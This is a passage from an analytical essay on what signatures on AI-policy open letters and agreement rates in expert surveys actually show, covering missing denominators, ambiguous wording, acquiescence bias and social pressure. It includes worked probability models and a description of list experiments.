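| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24) | companies and other organisations | 25 | more than 270 by August 3 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28) | employees of AI companies | 1,134 on the first day | 1,324 by August 2 |

The economists' letter is the clearest case of a text being revised to win a signature. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that he had not felt able to sign the initial version and helped revise it after the organisers contacted him. He most liked the ending, about steering AI "in a direction that complements humans". He did not say which words he had changed. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes this account in *We must do something. This is something.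 Therefore, we must do this* (2026) and guesses that Acemoglu contributed the part about steering.

The same ending put off Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Erik Brynjolfsson, the letter's lead organiser. McAfee goes through the letter line by line in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026). He had no problem with the first sentence, and disliked that the next paragraph put the risks before the benefits. But he objected mainly to the word "steer", which he took as a call to build controls before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. He rewrote the letter so that economists and policymakers would instead build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever happens.

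Smith also refused to sign, but he thought the letter was too vague to recommend any policy, whereas McAfee thought its ending clearly stated a philosophy he opposed. Smith worried that the organisers might later publish specific proposals and that people would associate him with them. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the statement "tight and vague", but for Smith that vagueness was a reason not to sign.

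Commentators noticed similar choices in *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought it was about as strong as a letter could be without losing important signatories. The drafters had asked for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, written "pace" instead of "pause", and not spelled out the full danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but expected that the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

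That's plausible, but Mowshowitz and Soares were both judging from the finished text, and neither cited an earlier draft. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026), so some people know which stronger versions, if any, the drafters considered.

Rivals can also agree on something quite specific. In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of sales of synthetic materials that could be used to make bioweapons (Fortune, 2026). It probably helped that the companies selling these materials, not AI companies, would do most of the screening.

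### The missing denominator

The headline of Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but not the number who could have signed. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask tried to estimate the share of each company's staff who had signed by dividing its signatures by its LinkedIn headcount, and Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

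| Employer | Headcount on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These figures help check the headline, but they don't mean that only 4 percent of employees supported the letter. It had been public for less than a day, and those who had not signed included people who opposed it, people who agreed but were nervous about signing, and people who had not yet heard of it. Nobody has published how many people at Anthropic had read the letter by that evening. The share of readers who had signed would be 36 percent if 1,500 had read it and 11 percent if 5,000 had.

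The Google row's numerator also probably includes some people who are missing from its denominator. The letter's website listed the row's signatories under "Google", and they included a security executive at Google Cloud, but the headcount of 10,219 is far too small for Google as a whole.

The count does provide a minimum. At least 546 people at Anthropic put their support on record, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. This refutes the claim that only outsiders want the option of a slowdown. We can't infer from it whether most employees want that option, or whether Anthropic's staff want it more than Google's. Anthropic's higher share could reflect stronger support, but its chief executive had signed, and word of the letter may have spread faster there.

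Compare the letter that OpenAI's employees wrote in November 2023, after the board fired Altman, to demand his return. About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed it, or 91 percent. With a known denominator and so few people missing, it hardly matters why the others didn't sign. Even if all of them were opposed, nine out of ten employees had backed the demand. (Whether they all did so willingly is another matter, since everyone could see who had signed.)

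Counting organisations is harder still. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a launch version of the open-weights letter, has 25 signatories, not including OpenAI or Google. Both had joined by the time Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 and credited "broad momentum". But a list that stays open will normally grow whether or not opinion is changing, much as the economists' list grew almost tenfold in two days. Microsoft counts itself and its subsidiary GitHub separately, and does the same for IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. A three-person startup would count as much as Google. The number of companies that declined an invitation is not public.

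Anthropic was the most conspicuous company not to sign the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic published its own position three days later. The company warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but also said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Its decision not to sign is therefore not enough to count it as favouring a ban.

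### People and companies that signed more than one

Several people signed more than one of these letters, even though journalists presented some of them as rivals. Silicon Canals reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dean Ball and Boaz Barak of OpenAI signed *We Must Act Now*. All three also appear in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, as does Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, whom The Decoder lists as a signatory of the economists' letter. Amodei signed both *Pacing the Frontier* and the June letter on bioweapons.

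There are probably others, but no outsider can check the lists completely, because 267 of the 1,134 people on the first-day list withheld their names. Anyone who adds up the totals to show how many experts are calling for action will count some people twice.

The overlap between companies and their staff is larger. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the open-weights letter as companies, and 330 OpenAI employees, 191 Google employees and 62 Meta employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. OpenAI then endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* too. One can consistently oppose early restrictions on open models and want governments to have a way of slowing AI development in an emergency. Comparing 270 with 1,324 therefore can't show that the industry prefers restraint to openness, because the first number counts organisations and the second counts people, some of whom work for those organisations.

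### How to repair the record

Conference organisers could publish every version of every principle put to a vote, including the versions that failed, with the numbers for, against and undecided. This would have taken the Asilomar organisers very little extra work, because they had already asked all the attendees about each version. Readers could then see which words lost votes and how much of the original list survived.

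The organisers of an open letter know whom they approached before the launch, often the best-known experts, even if they can't know how many other people saw it online and didn't sign. They could report, for example, that they asked 300 people, of whom 120 signed, 70 declined and 110 never replied. They could also publish the main drafts and the reasons people gave for refusing. If 40 of the 70 thought the proposal went too far and 30 thought it was too weak, a legislator would learn more from that than from another hundred signatures.

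McAfee has already written an alternative ending to the economists' letter. Researchers could send it to everyone who signed the original and ask which version they prefer and whether they would have signed both. The answers would begin to show how many of the nearly 2,000 signatories want to steer AI, as Acemoglu does, and how many only want economists to pay attention to it.

Organisers have some good reasons to be reluctant to publish drafts and refusals. People may bargain less freely if they expect early drafts to become public, and someone who is afraid of an employer won't want to explain a refusal under their own name. Publishing the drafts a few months later and reporting refusals as anonymous totals would solve most of these problems. A less respectable reason is that a list of refusals makes a letter less impressive, so a journalist who receives an open letter might ask the organisers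 how many people turned them down.

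## How one sentence carries several readings

Even if organisers published every draft and refusal, outsiders would still have to guess what each signatory took the final wording to mean. Dan Weld and Roman Yampolskiy both signed "Capability Caution", the Asilomar principle against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute published their comments side by side.

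Weld accepted the rule about evidence that he found in the sentence, and he signed despite rejecting what he read as a hint that superhuman AI was close.

Yampolskiy wanted safety researchers to assume that AI will become maximally capable, much as cryptographers assume the worst case by default. Read as a prediction, this would itself be a strong assumption about upper limits, but someone with no idea where the limits are could still adopt it as a rule for planning.

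Yampolskiy may have read the principle as the same modest rule about evidence that Weld accepted, rather than as a demand to prepare, and then explained why he cared about it. One way to find out would be to ask both men whether a safety team would break the principle if it made no claims about AI's limits but planned only for modest systems. If Yampolskiy said yes and Weld said no, they would have different readings. If both said no, but Yampolskiy added that the team was being foolish, they would share a reading and have different reasons for supporting it.

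In other comments on the institute's page, Toby Walsh and Stanford University's Stefano Ermon both supported the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Walsh feared that armies would use "stupid AI" that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and that this would destabilise the world. Ermon didn't want his own research to harm people or start wars. They seem to have had the same arms race in mind but opposed it for different reasons. Weapons that were better at telling civilians from combatants would address part of Walsh's objection but none of Ermon's.

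The privacy principle gives people the right to control "the data they generate". Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported it because he wanted control over the "persona" that AI creates from such data, including personality traits and emotional make-up. But a company's software generates the guesses about someone's temperament. A company could let customers see and delete everything they had typed and still keep those guesses. That would satisfy the wording but not Banavar, who read the principle as covering the guesses too.

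### What charitable reading does to a percentage

Suppose that a sentence has k readings and that a respondent finds each of them acceptable with probability q, independently of the others. A charitable respondent endorses the sentence if at least one reading is acceptable. Such a person refuses only after rejecting all k readings, which has probability (1 − q)^k. Therefore:

Probability of endorsing the sentence = 1 − (1 − q)^k

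Probability of accepting every reading = q^k

If q is 0.6 and there are three readings, the probability of endorsement is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. The probability of accepting all three is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. The table keeps q at 0.6 and varies the number of readings.

| Number of readings | Support for each reading | Endorse the sentence | Accept every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
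| 2 | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% | 22% |
| 4 | 60% | 97% | 13% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | 8% |

With three readings and 1,000 respondents, about 936 people would endorse the sentence. Of these, 288 would accept only one reading, 432 would accept two and 216 would accept all three. If a regulator enforced one of the readings, 600 people would approve. The other 336 endorsers, more than a third of all respondents, would have endorsed the sentence under a different reading.

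In conversation, people normally assume that a speaker means something sensible. If a statement is silly on one reading and reasonable on another, a respondent will usually take the reasonable one, and this charitable reading is not dishonest or careless.

Some people read more strictly and endorse a sentence only if they could accept every meaning that others might give it. Noah Smith read the economists' letter of July 2026 in roughly this way when he refused to sign it for fear of being associated with later proposals. If everyone read like that, only 22 percent would endorse the sentence with three readings. Other people don't notice that the sentence has several readings and respond to the first one that comes to mind. If the reading that comes to mind is unrelated to which readings they accept, 60 percent of them will endorse the sentence. The same opinions can therefore produce a figure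 of 22, 60 or 94 percent, and a real group will contain some of each kind of reader. If half of the respondents were charitable and half responded to the first reading they thought of, 77 percent would endorse the sentence.

The assumption that people judge each reading independently is unrealistic. If the same 60 percent of people accept all three readings and the other 40 percent reject all three, endorsement is 60 percent however charitably they read the sentence.

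Many principles probably have a mild reading and a demanding one, and anyone who accepts the demanding one also accepts the mild one. Suppose 95 percent of experts want to avoid unfounded claims about AI's limits, and 40 percent also want to plan for maximal capability. "Capability Caution" would then get 95 percent support if the experts read it charitably, because that is the support for its mildest reading, and 40 percent if they read it strictly.

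Opposed readings can raise endorsement of a sentence to 100%. If half of a group wants AI development to speed up and the other half wants it to slow down, everyone can endorse the sentence "AI should develop at an appropriate pace", though nobody accepts both readings.

The model can't be used to infer what a group believes from how many of its members agree with a statement. Seven statements in the 2023 AGI survey won 98 percent agreement. A statement with a single reading that 98 percent of experts accept would produce that figure, but so would one with three independent readings that 73 percent accept each, or five that 54 percent accept each. A statement with three independent readings at 54 percent support each would also have passed the 90 percent threshold at Asilomar. These calculations don't show that the experts in either group were divided, and sentences don't have a fixed number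 of readings to put into the formula.

### How far people differ on ordinary words

Respondents can choose a charitable or strict reading only if they notice that more than one is possible. Psychologists have found that people often don't notice, even with very common words.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online task marketplace. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person received one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other items. For each pair, they said which item was more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair appeared twice so that the researchers could separate stable opinions from guesses. Participants also estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they did.

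People matched their own earlier answers 88 percent of the time. The researchers put agreement between different people at 50 percent on average, and as low as 33 percent for some words. The last two figures are hard to interpret. They cannot be simple rates of matching answers, because two people picked at random must match about half the time on a choice between two options, even when opinion is evenly split. Better evidence comes from a statistical model that sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model was weighted toward fewer groups and allowed for people's inconsistency. With about 100 people per word, it still found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

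A second experiment, with 1,000 people and a different task, gave similar numbers. Participants answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

The participants had little idea how much they differed. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true proportion was close to zero or as high as 80 percent. Their estimates rose only when actual agreement exceeded 80 percent.

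Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still identify the same animals as seals. The experiments therefore show differences in what people associate with a word, which may or may not lead them to read a sentence differently. The disagreement might not even be about seals, since Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ over descriptive words such as "graceful". The participants were also members of the public. Experts share more training, but training can also lead people to use words differently. The researchers cite work showing that philosophers apply "knowledge" differently from other academics, and they note that biologists dispute the meaning of "species" and "gene".

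### When the question has an official meaning

Survey methodologists have studied whether people give the answer that a question's wording was meant to elicit, which is closer to the reading of a principle. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) used 12 questions from US government surveys, each with an official definition of its main term. Fifty-five Census Bureau interviewers telephoned 109 people in a laboratory. The respondents answered about fictional characters, using receipts, floor plans and job descriptions, so every question had a correct answer. The interviewers could not see these documents.

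Half of the cases were straightforward and half were awkward. Someone with a receipt for an end table had clearly bought household furniture, but someone with a receipt for a floor lamp had not, because the official definition excludes lamps. Similarly, the government counts a babysitter who works for several families as having only one job.

Conrad and Schober (2005) review their experiments in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*. Almost everyone answered correctly on the plain cases, but accuracy on the awkward ones depended on what the interviewer could say. On those cases, only 28 percent of answers were correct when interviewers had to leave the meaning up to the respondent, compared with 87 percent when interviewers could explain terms in their own words, whether or not anyone had asked. Interviews that allowed these explanations took a median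 of about eleven and a half minutes, instead of three and a half.

The researchers made the awkward cases awkward on purpose, so 28 percent is not an estimate of how well people understand surveys in general. A national telephone study, *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), gives a better idea. Interviewers asked 227 people ten questions about housing and purchases, then asked them again about a week later. The first interviewer always read the questions without explaining them. The second did the same for 118 people but could explain terms to the other 109.

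People who heard no explanations of the questions changed 11.0 percent of their answers between the two interviews, which is normal for surveys of this kind. Those whose second interviewer could explain the questions changed 21.8 percent. One respondent said five people lived in the home and mentioned a sister at college. The first interviewer let the respondent decide whether to count her, and recorded five. The second explained that people living away at school did not count, and the answer became four.

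The explanations seem to have improved people's answers rather than just unsettling them, as a different style of interview might. The researchers asked everyone who reported a purchase to list what they had bought. In the first interviews, 57 percent of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second interviews, the figure was still 57 percent without explanations, but 95 percent with them.

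In the explanatory interviews that the researchers transcribed, respondents asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, even though interviewers had encouraged them to ask whenever they had the slightest doubt. The review suggests that respondents assume a question's writer chose words they would understand, and that a misreading has no consequences for them. In another experiment, people looked up definitions for 23 percent of awkward cases when filling in a web survey, and for 48 percent when they needed the same information to find out the rent on a house. Someone deciding whether to sign a public letter has more to lose from a misreading than someone filling in an anonymous survey, and so probably reads more carefully.

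These experiments provide unusually clean evidence that people read the same word differently, because differences in their reasons explain little of the disagreement. People don't use a theory of society to decide whether a floor lamp is furniture.

Not every misreading changes an answer. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports 131 interviews about tobacco, after which respondents answered the same questions again with standard definitions. Twelve percent changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their lives. According to Conrad and Schober's review, some people had included marijuana, while others had left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves. But a person who has never smoked anything will say no under any definition. Similarly, an expert who wants every kind of outside audit will endorse a statement about audits whichever kind it means. Even if the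 word has four meanings, an analyst can ignore the ambiguity for that expert.

Most of this research concerned facts and behaviour, and endorsing a principle is closer to giving an opinion. The review found that people's interpretations of terms vary at least as much in attitude questions as in factual ones, but the effect on their answers is less clear. In *Conversational interviewing and the comprehension of opinion questions*, Hubbard, Antoun and Conrad (2012) tested explanations by having interviewers repeat ten questions at the end of a national consumer survey. Explanations again led more people to change their answers, but the increase came largely from one opinion question and one question about behaviour. Different readings may therefore have a large effect on endorsement of some AI principles and almost none on others.

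A government department can tell the interviewer what it meant by "furniture", but nobody has an official definition of "human values". If the drafters supplied one, some of the people who had endorsed the principle might find that they opposed it.

### What signatories of the Pause Letter wanted

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). They received contributions from 37 people and spoke with 21 of them.

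Almost none of the signatories had much hope that the pause would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any of them expected it. Some would have welcomed a pause, including Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, who thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Others thought a six-month pause was the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University disagreed with the request and the reasons given for it. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line".

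The signatories' fears varied just as much, and most signatories did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Most mentioned job losses to some degree. Vardi worried about cognitive and economic polarisation and better phishing emails, and Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about countries using AI in war. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the treatment of low-paid content moderators. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools at MIT, feared for human survival and argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build it.

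These fears are different reasons for a view the signatories shared. Everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought AI companies were moving too fast, and no one wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market. The reasons matter for what should happen next, because a law on working conditions for moderators would not address Koppel's fear, and a ban on larger models would not stop the phishing emails that worry Vardi.

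Koppel and Perilli differed in what they wanted as well as in their reasons. Koppel wanted more than the letter requested, believing that systems more powerful than GPT-4 were unsafe to develop at all. Perilli did not want the letter's main request to be met. He did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing", although he wanted regulators to be able to inspect how models were trained.

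Both men seem to have understood what a pause was but differed about what it meant to sign, so this isn't a clear case of different readings either. Koppel said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously, and Perilli saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from journalists and regulators. For both of them, signing was partly a way to draw attention. A legislator who takes each name as a vote for a pause would be right about Reiner's opinion but wrong about Perilli's, even though everyone had understood the text.

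Length adds another complication. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that "on average" its sentiment matched his beliefs. He didn't need to find an acceptable reading of every sentence, because he could reject some outright and still sign. Readers therefore can't assume that the signatories of a long letter agree with any particular line in it.

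The interviews can't show how common any of these attitudes were. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The students had also written to nearly every early signatory from MIT, hoping for more replies. But even a few signatories like Perilli are enough to show that signing the letter didn't necessarily mean wanting a pause.

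### What others take a signature to mean

Signatories have little control over how the public reads a text they have signed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. News outlets then ran headlines saying that experts thought AI could cause human extinction. Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the coverage surprised him because he did not believe AI posed such a risk. He thought he had signed a statement that AI was a serious risk, comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, but no cause for panic.

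Schneier took the comparison as the point of the sentence, while the headline writers took it to be the extinction. The headline writers' reading is closer to the grammar, since it is odd to call for reducing a risk that one thinks doesn't exist. But pandemics and nuclear wars can be terrible without killing everyone, so someone who started from the comparison could easily read the sentence as Schneier did. Nobody knows how many of the other signatories read it that way.

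Some people decline to sign because they foresee this problem. One person explained in an online discussion why they would not sign the Pause Letter, which proposed that companies use the pause to develop protocols that would make AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. This person doubted that such protocols existed. They feared that if they signed, critics would later ask why they had endorsed a letter saying companies could find such protocols within six months, and would stop trusting them to mean what they said in public.

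Another participant replied that the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so someone who expected the search for protocols to fail could read it as supporting an indefinite pause. The first writer had missed those words and conceded the point, but still refused to sign because they also distrusted the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause.

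## How question format and social pressure raise agreement

People can understand a sentence as its drafter meant it and still endorse it without believing it. Some agree out of habit or to save effort. Others agree because a colleague, employer or researcher might think less of them if they didn't. These answers look the same as sincere ones in a table of results, but experiments give some idea of how common they are.

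### Agreeing out of habit

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. For example, someone might agree that they rarely feel sad and, a few pages later, that they often do. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) describes three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people are polite and dislike friction. Some defer to the researchers, assuming they believe the statements. Others stop thinking early, usually at "agree", because people tend to look for reasons why a statement might be true before reasons why it might be false. This third explanation is the most likely one in the 2023 AGI survey, where experts spent roughly fifteen seconds on each answer.

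Researchers can measure acquiescence by randomly assigning people to read either a statement or its opposite. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) did this in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* with political news, some of it false. For example, some people read "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others read that he did not. Without acquiescence, the proportion who accept the first version should equal the proportion who reject the second. The average gap was 12 points among 2,193 people on one online platform and 5 points among 3,036 people on a better one, a difference the researchers attribute to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. On the better platform, education had no effect on acquiescence, although older studies had found that educated people were the least prone to it.

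AI experts answering questions about their own field are presumably more attentive than people taking online surveys for money, so 5 points is a better guess for them than 12, and even 5 may be too high. A bias of that size would also barely change a near-unanimous result. Suppose a proportion a of respondents agree with everything, and a proportion t of the rest agree because they support the statement.

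Reported agreement = a + (1 − a)t

Amount added by acquiescence = a(1 − t)

In this model, the gap between the two versions of a question equals a. If a is 5 percent, acquiescence adds 3.5 points to a statement with 30 percent support but only half a point to one with 90 percent support, because fewer people would otherwise have disagreed. To raise support from 80 percent to the 98 percent that seven statements received in the AGI survey, nine out of ten respondents would have to agree with everything. Clearly they didn't, since fewer than half agreed that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models.

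The model is too simple if people acquiesce mainly when they have no firm view, because acquiescence could then raise agreement more for unfamiliar practices than for familiar ones. The AGI survey can't show whether this happened, because everyone saw the same version of each statement.

Acquiescence can also make unrelated opinions look connected. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports from 160 tests that it can severely distort the relationship between two attitudes, and even reverse its direction. Field's clusters of expert beliefs came from agree/disagree statements, so acquiescence could have distorted them. But if 5 percent of the experts agreed with everything, and the rest had an independent 35 percent chance of agreeing with each of two statements, the correlation would be only about 0.08, below Field's minimum of 0.25. At least 20 percent of the experts must have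 agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks were overstated, and the same 5 percent would explain only a quarter of that overlap.

### Questions whose answers name the quantity

A survey can avoid asking about agreement by using what Saris and colleagues call an item-specific question, such as "How would you rate your health?", with answers from "excellent" to "bad". The agree/disagree version asks how far someone agrees that their health is excellent. The respondent has to judge their health and then translate that judgement into a degree of agreement, which people do differently. Someone who is always happy might disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because "generally" is too weak. One person might answer "strongly disagree" to mean they are very unhappy, and another to mean they are very sure of their answer.

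The researchers compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Respondents answered questions on the same topic in two formats, usually about an hour apart, and some were assigned formats at random. The researchers then estimated the quality of each question from 0 to 1. Quality is the proportion of the variation in answers that comes from differences in opinion, rather than from random error or people's habits in using the answer scale.

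| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.75 | 0.19 with "rarely", 0.39 with "usually" |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.80 | 0.61 (true/not true) |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

These are averages over the questions on each topic, but the first row leaves out a question about whether doctors keep the truth from patients. Quality was poor for that question in every format, probably because patients can't know the answer. Quality stayed low in the agree/disagree format even with more answer options. In the last experiment, an 11-point agreement scale averaged only 0.27.

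The third row somewhat exaggerates the advantage of item-specific questions. When the researchers repeated those questions later in the survey, where the agree/disagree questions were, their quality was 0.76 instead of 0.87. The two formats also differed in substance. The item-specific question asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the agree/disagree question asked whether it should allow more. Someone happy with a high current level would choose "many" but disagree with "more".

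Even so, the differences are large and appear in nearly every country. They don't show how much an AI survey's figures would fall if its questions used another format, because a noisy question can understate support as well as overstate it. Saris and colleagues also could not tell how much of the noise came from acquiescence and how much from respondents using the scale in different ways.

An item-specific version of the audit statement might ask how many of its powerful models a lab should submit for outside audits before release, with answers from "none" to "all". Respondents couldn't agree out of habit, because there would be no statement to agree with. An answer of "most" would also show that a respondent wouldn't require audits for every model, which "somewhat agree" leaves unclear.

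### Pressure from other people

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that one thinks others approve of. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, prefer the broader term "sensitivity bias", because people may also misreport out of fear of punishment or to think well of themselves. On their theory, the bias occurs only if the respondent has an audience in mind (which may be their own conscience), believes that this audience could learn or guess the answer and prefers a particular one, and expects a different answer to have bad consequences.

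The economist Timur Kuran uses "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting one's preferences because of perceived social pressure. People can do this in public acts, such as signing a letter, as well as in survey answers. Blair and colleagues apply the term to dictatorships, where citizens may profess more support for the government than they feel. People can also hide support, as did the person at a leading AI company who would have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* but feared professional consequences.

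If enough people hide their opinions, they may misjudge what others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a view but think most others accept it. A class of confused students may stay silent because each takes the others' silence for understanding. A small public act can correct the mistake. Blair and colleagues mention accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall in which small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans that others also disliked the regime.

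The number of signatures on a letter can therefore be a poor measure of private opinion. Imagine a company with 100 employees who all privately support a letter. One will sign whatever happens, another will sign after one colleague has, another after two, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. Everyone ends up signing. But if the second person waits for two signatures instead of one, only the first person signs, even though all 100 still support the letter. Kuran used models of this kind to explain why revolutions take people by surprise.

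The four mechanisms predict different results for a signature, a survey that records names and an anonymous survey.

| | Public signature | Named survey | Anonymous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | little effect, because ignoring a letter is easier than signing it | raises agreement | raises agreement, though perhaps less among people who defer to researchers |
| Social desirability bias | raises or lowers support, depending on whose approval matters | moves answers towards what researchers or colleagues seem to want | mostly disappears, except for the wish to think well of oneself |
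| Preference falsification | widest gap between public and private views | smaller gap if few people will see the answers | no gap if respondents trust the anonymity |
| Pluralistic ignorance | signatures stay few, or arrive in a rush | people lean towards what they wrongly take to be the majority view | private views emerge, but people still misjudge the majority |

Researchers can test for pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and an estimate of how many colleagues share it. If 80 percent of a lab's staff supported a pause but guessed that only 30 percent did, few signatures would be poor evidence of opposition.

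### How much pressure were the AI experts under?

We can check the AGI survey against the four conditions. The audience might have been an employer, colleagues or the researchers running the survey. Employers and colleagues could hardly have learned anyone's answers, because the researchers collected names in a separate questionnaire and promised not to publish demographic data or written comments. Thirty-three of the 51 respondents agreed to be listed publicly, but only as participants.

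Respondents may not have been sure that they were anonymous to the researchers. The researchers knew many of the people they invited, held a workshop for them while the survey was running, and asked each respondent's sector and gender, which might narrow down who gave a response in a pool of 92. Respondents could also guess which answer the researchers preferred, since people who compile a list of 50 good practices probably favour most of them. But disagreeing would probably have caused mild embarrassment at most, so social pressure was probably weak.

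Anonymity doesn't remove the effects of self-image or loyalty. An engineer who wants to feel responsible may not admit, even in private, that they think some risk assessments are a waste of time. Someone who is proud of their employer may sincerely think better of whatever it does.

These possibilities complicate the already shaky finding that lab staff agreed more than the others overall. Their answers could reflect sincere support, a wish to make labs look responsible, or approval of what labs already did. A wish to look responsible doesn't explain the pattern well on its own, because it would have given lab staff good reason to rate pausing and notifying governments highly, and they were less enthusiastic than the others about both. They were more enthusiastic about background checks for senior people (1.6 against 1.2 for everyone else, on a scale from −2 to 2) and about independent researchers'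 access to deployed models (1.4, against 1.0 among academics and 0.8 among civil society). None of these individual differences was statistically significant.

Respondents as a whole tended to prefer practices that labs had already adopted. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports mean scores of 1.9 for risk assessments before deployment and 1.8 for red teaming, two practices labs already followed. Chief risk officers and board risk committees, which the researchers could not find at any lab, each had a mean of 1.4. But this pattern may exist because labs adopted the best ideas first.

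Bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, would have allowed a better test if the questionnaire had asked which lab people worked at. OpenAI had just announced a bounty programme, and the researchers found nothing similar at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. If people approve of whatever their employer does, OpenAI's staff should have rated bounties higher than staff at the other two labs did, but not red teaming, which all three labs practised. Asking the same employees before and after their company adopted a practice would be an even better test, because people who already like a practice may choose to work where it exists.

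To test whether lab staff endorse principles to look good, researchers could tell a random half that their answers would appear under their names and promise the other half anonymity. Higher agreement in the named group would suggest that people were managing appearances. Sincere support should be about the same in both groups. It should also show up in choices that demand something of employees, such as whether to ask their own managers to make time for an audit.

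### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count. Blair and colleagues explain the method with a survey about vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. Interviewers read one random group a list of four events, such as politicians putting up posters nearby. They read another group the same four plus "You received money from a party or politician." People said how many of the events had happened to them, but not which ones. The average count was 1.73 for the short list and 1.93 for the long one. Because the groups were random and therefore similar, the extra 0.20 must come from the fifth event, so about 20 percent had received money. Asking directly gave a similar figure. For a third group, the fifth event was voting for a party because of the money. The estimate was about 23 percent, far more than the share who admitted it when asked directly.

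Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, note that many researchers use this simple difference between means.

Estimated support = mean count for the long list − mean count for the short list

Variance = (variance of long-list counts ÷ number of people given the long list) + (variance of short-list counts ÷ number of people given the short list)

In a survey of AI experts, the extra item could be that labs should commission outside audits, listed among several harmless opinions. An opponent of audits could report agreeing with two items without revealing which two. But anyone who agreed with none would have to report zero, revealing that they don't support audits, so the list needs at least one opinion that nearly everyone holds. The method also fails if people lie about the count or if the extra item changes how they judge the others.

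With 51 experts, 26 would see the long list and 25 the short one. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/26 + 1/25) = 0.28, or 28 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 55 points in each direction, so an estimate of 90 percent would be compatible with anything from 35 percent support to unanimity. If all 51 experts answered a direct question and 90 percent agreed, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/51), or about 4 points.

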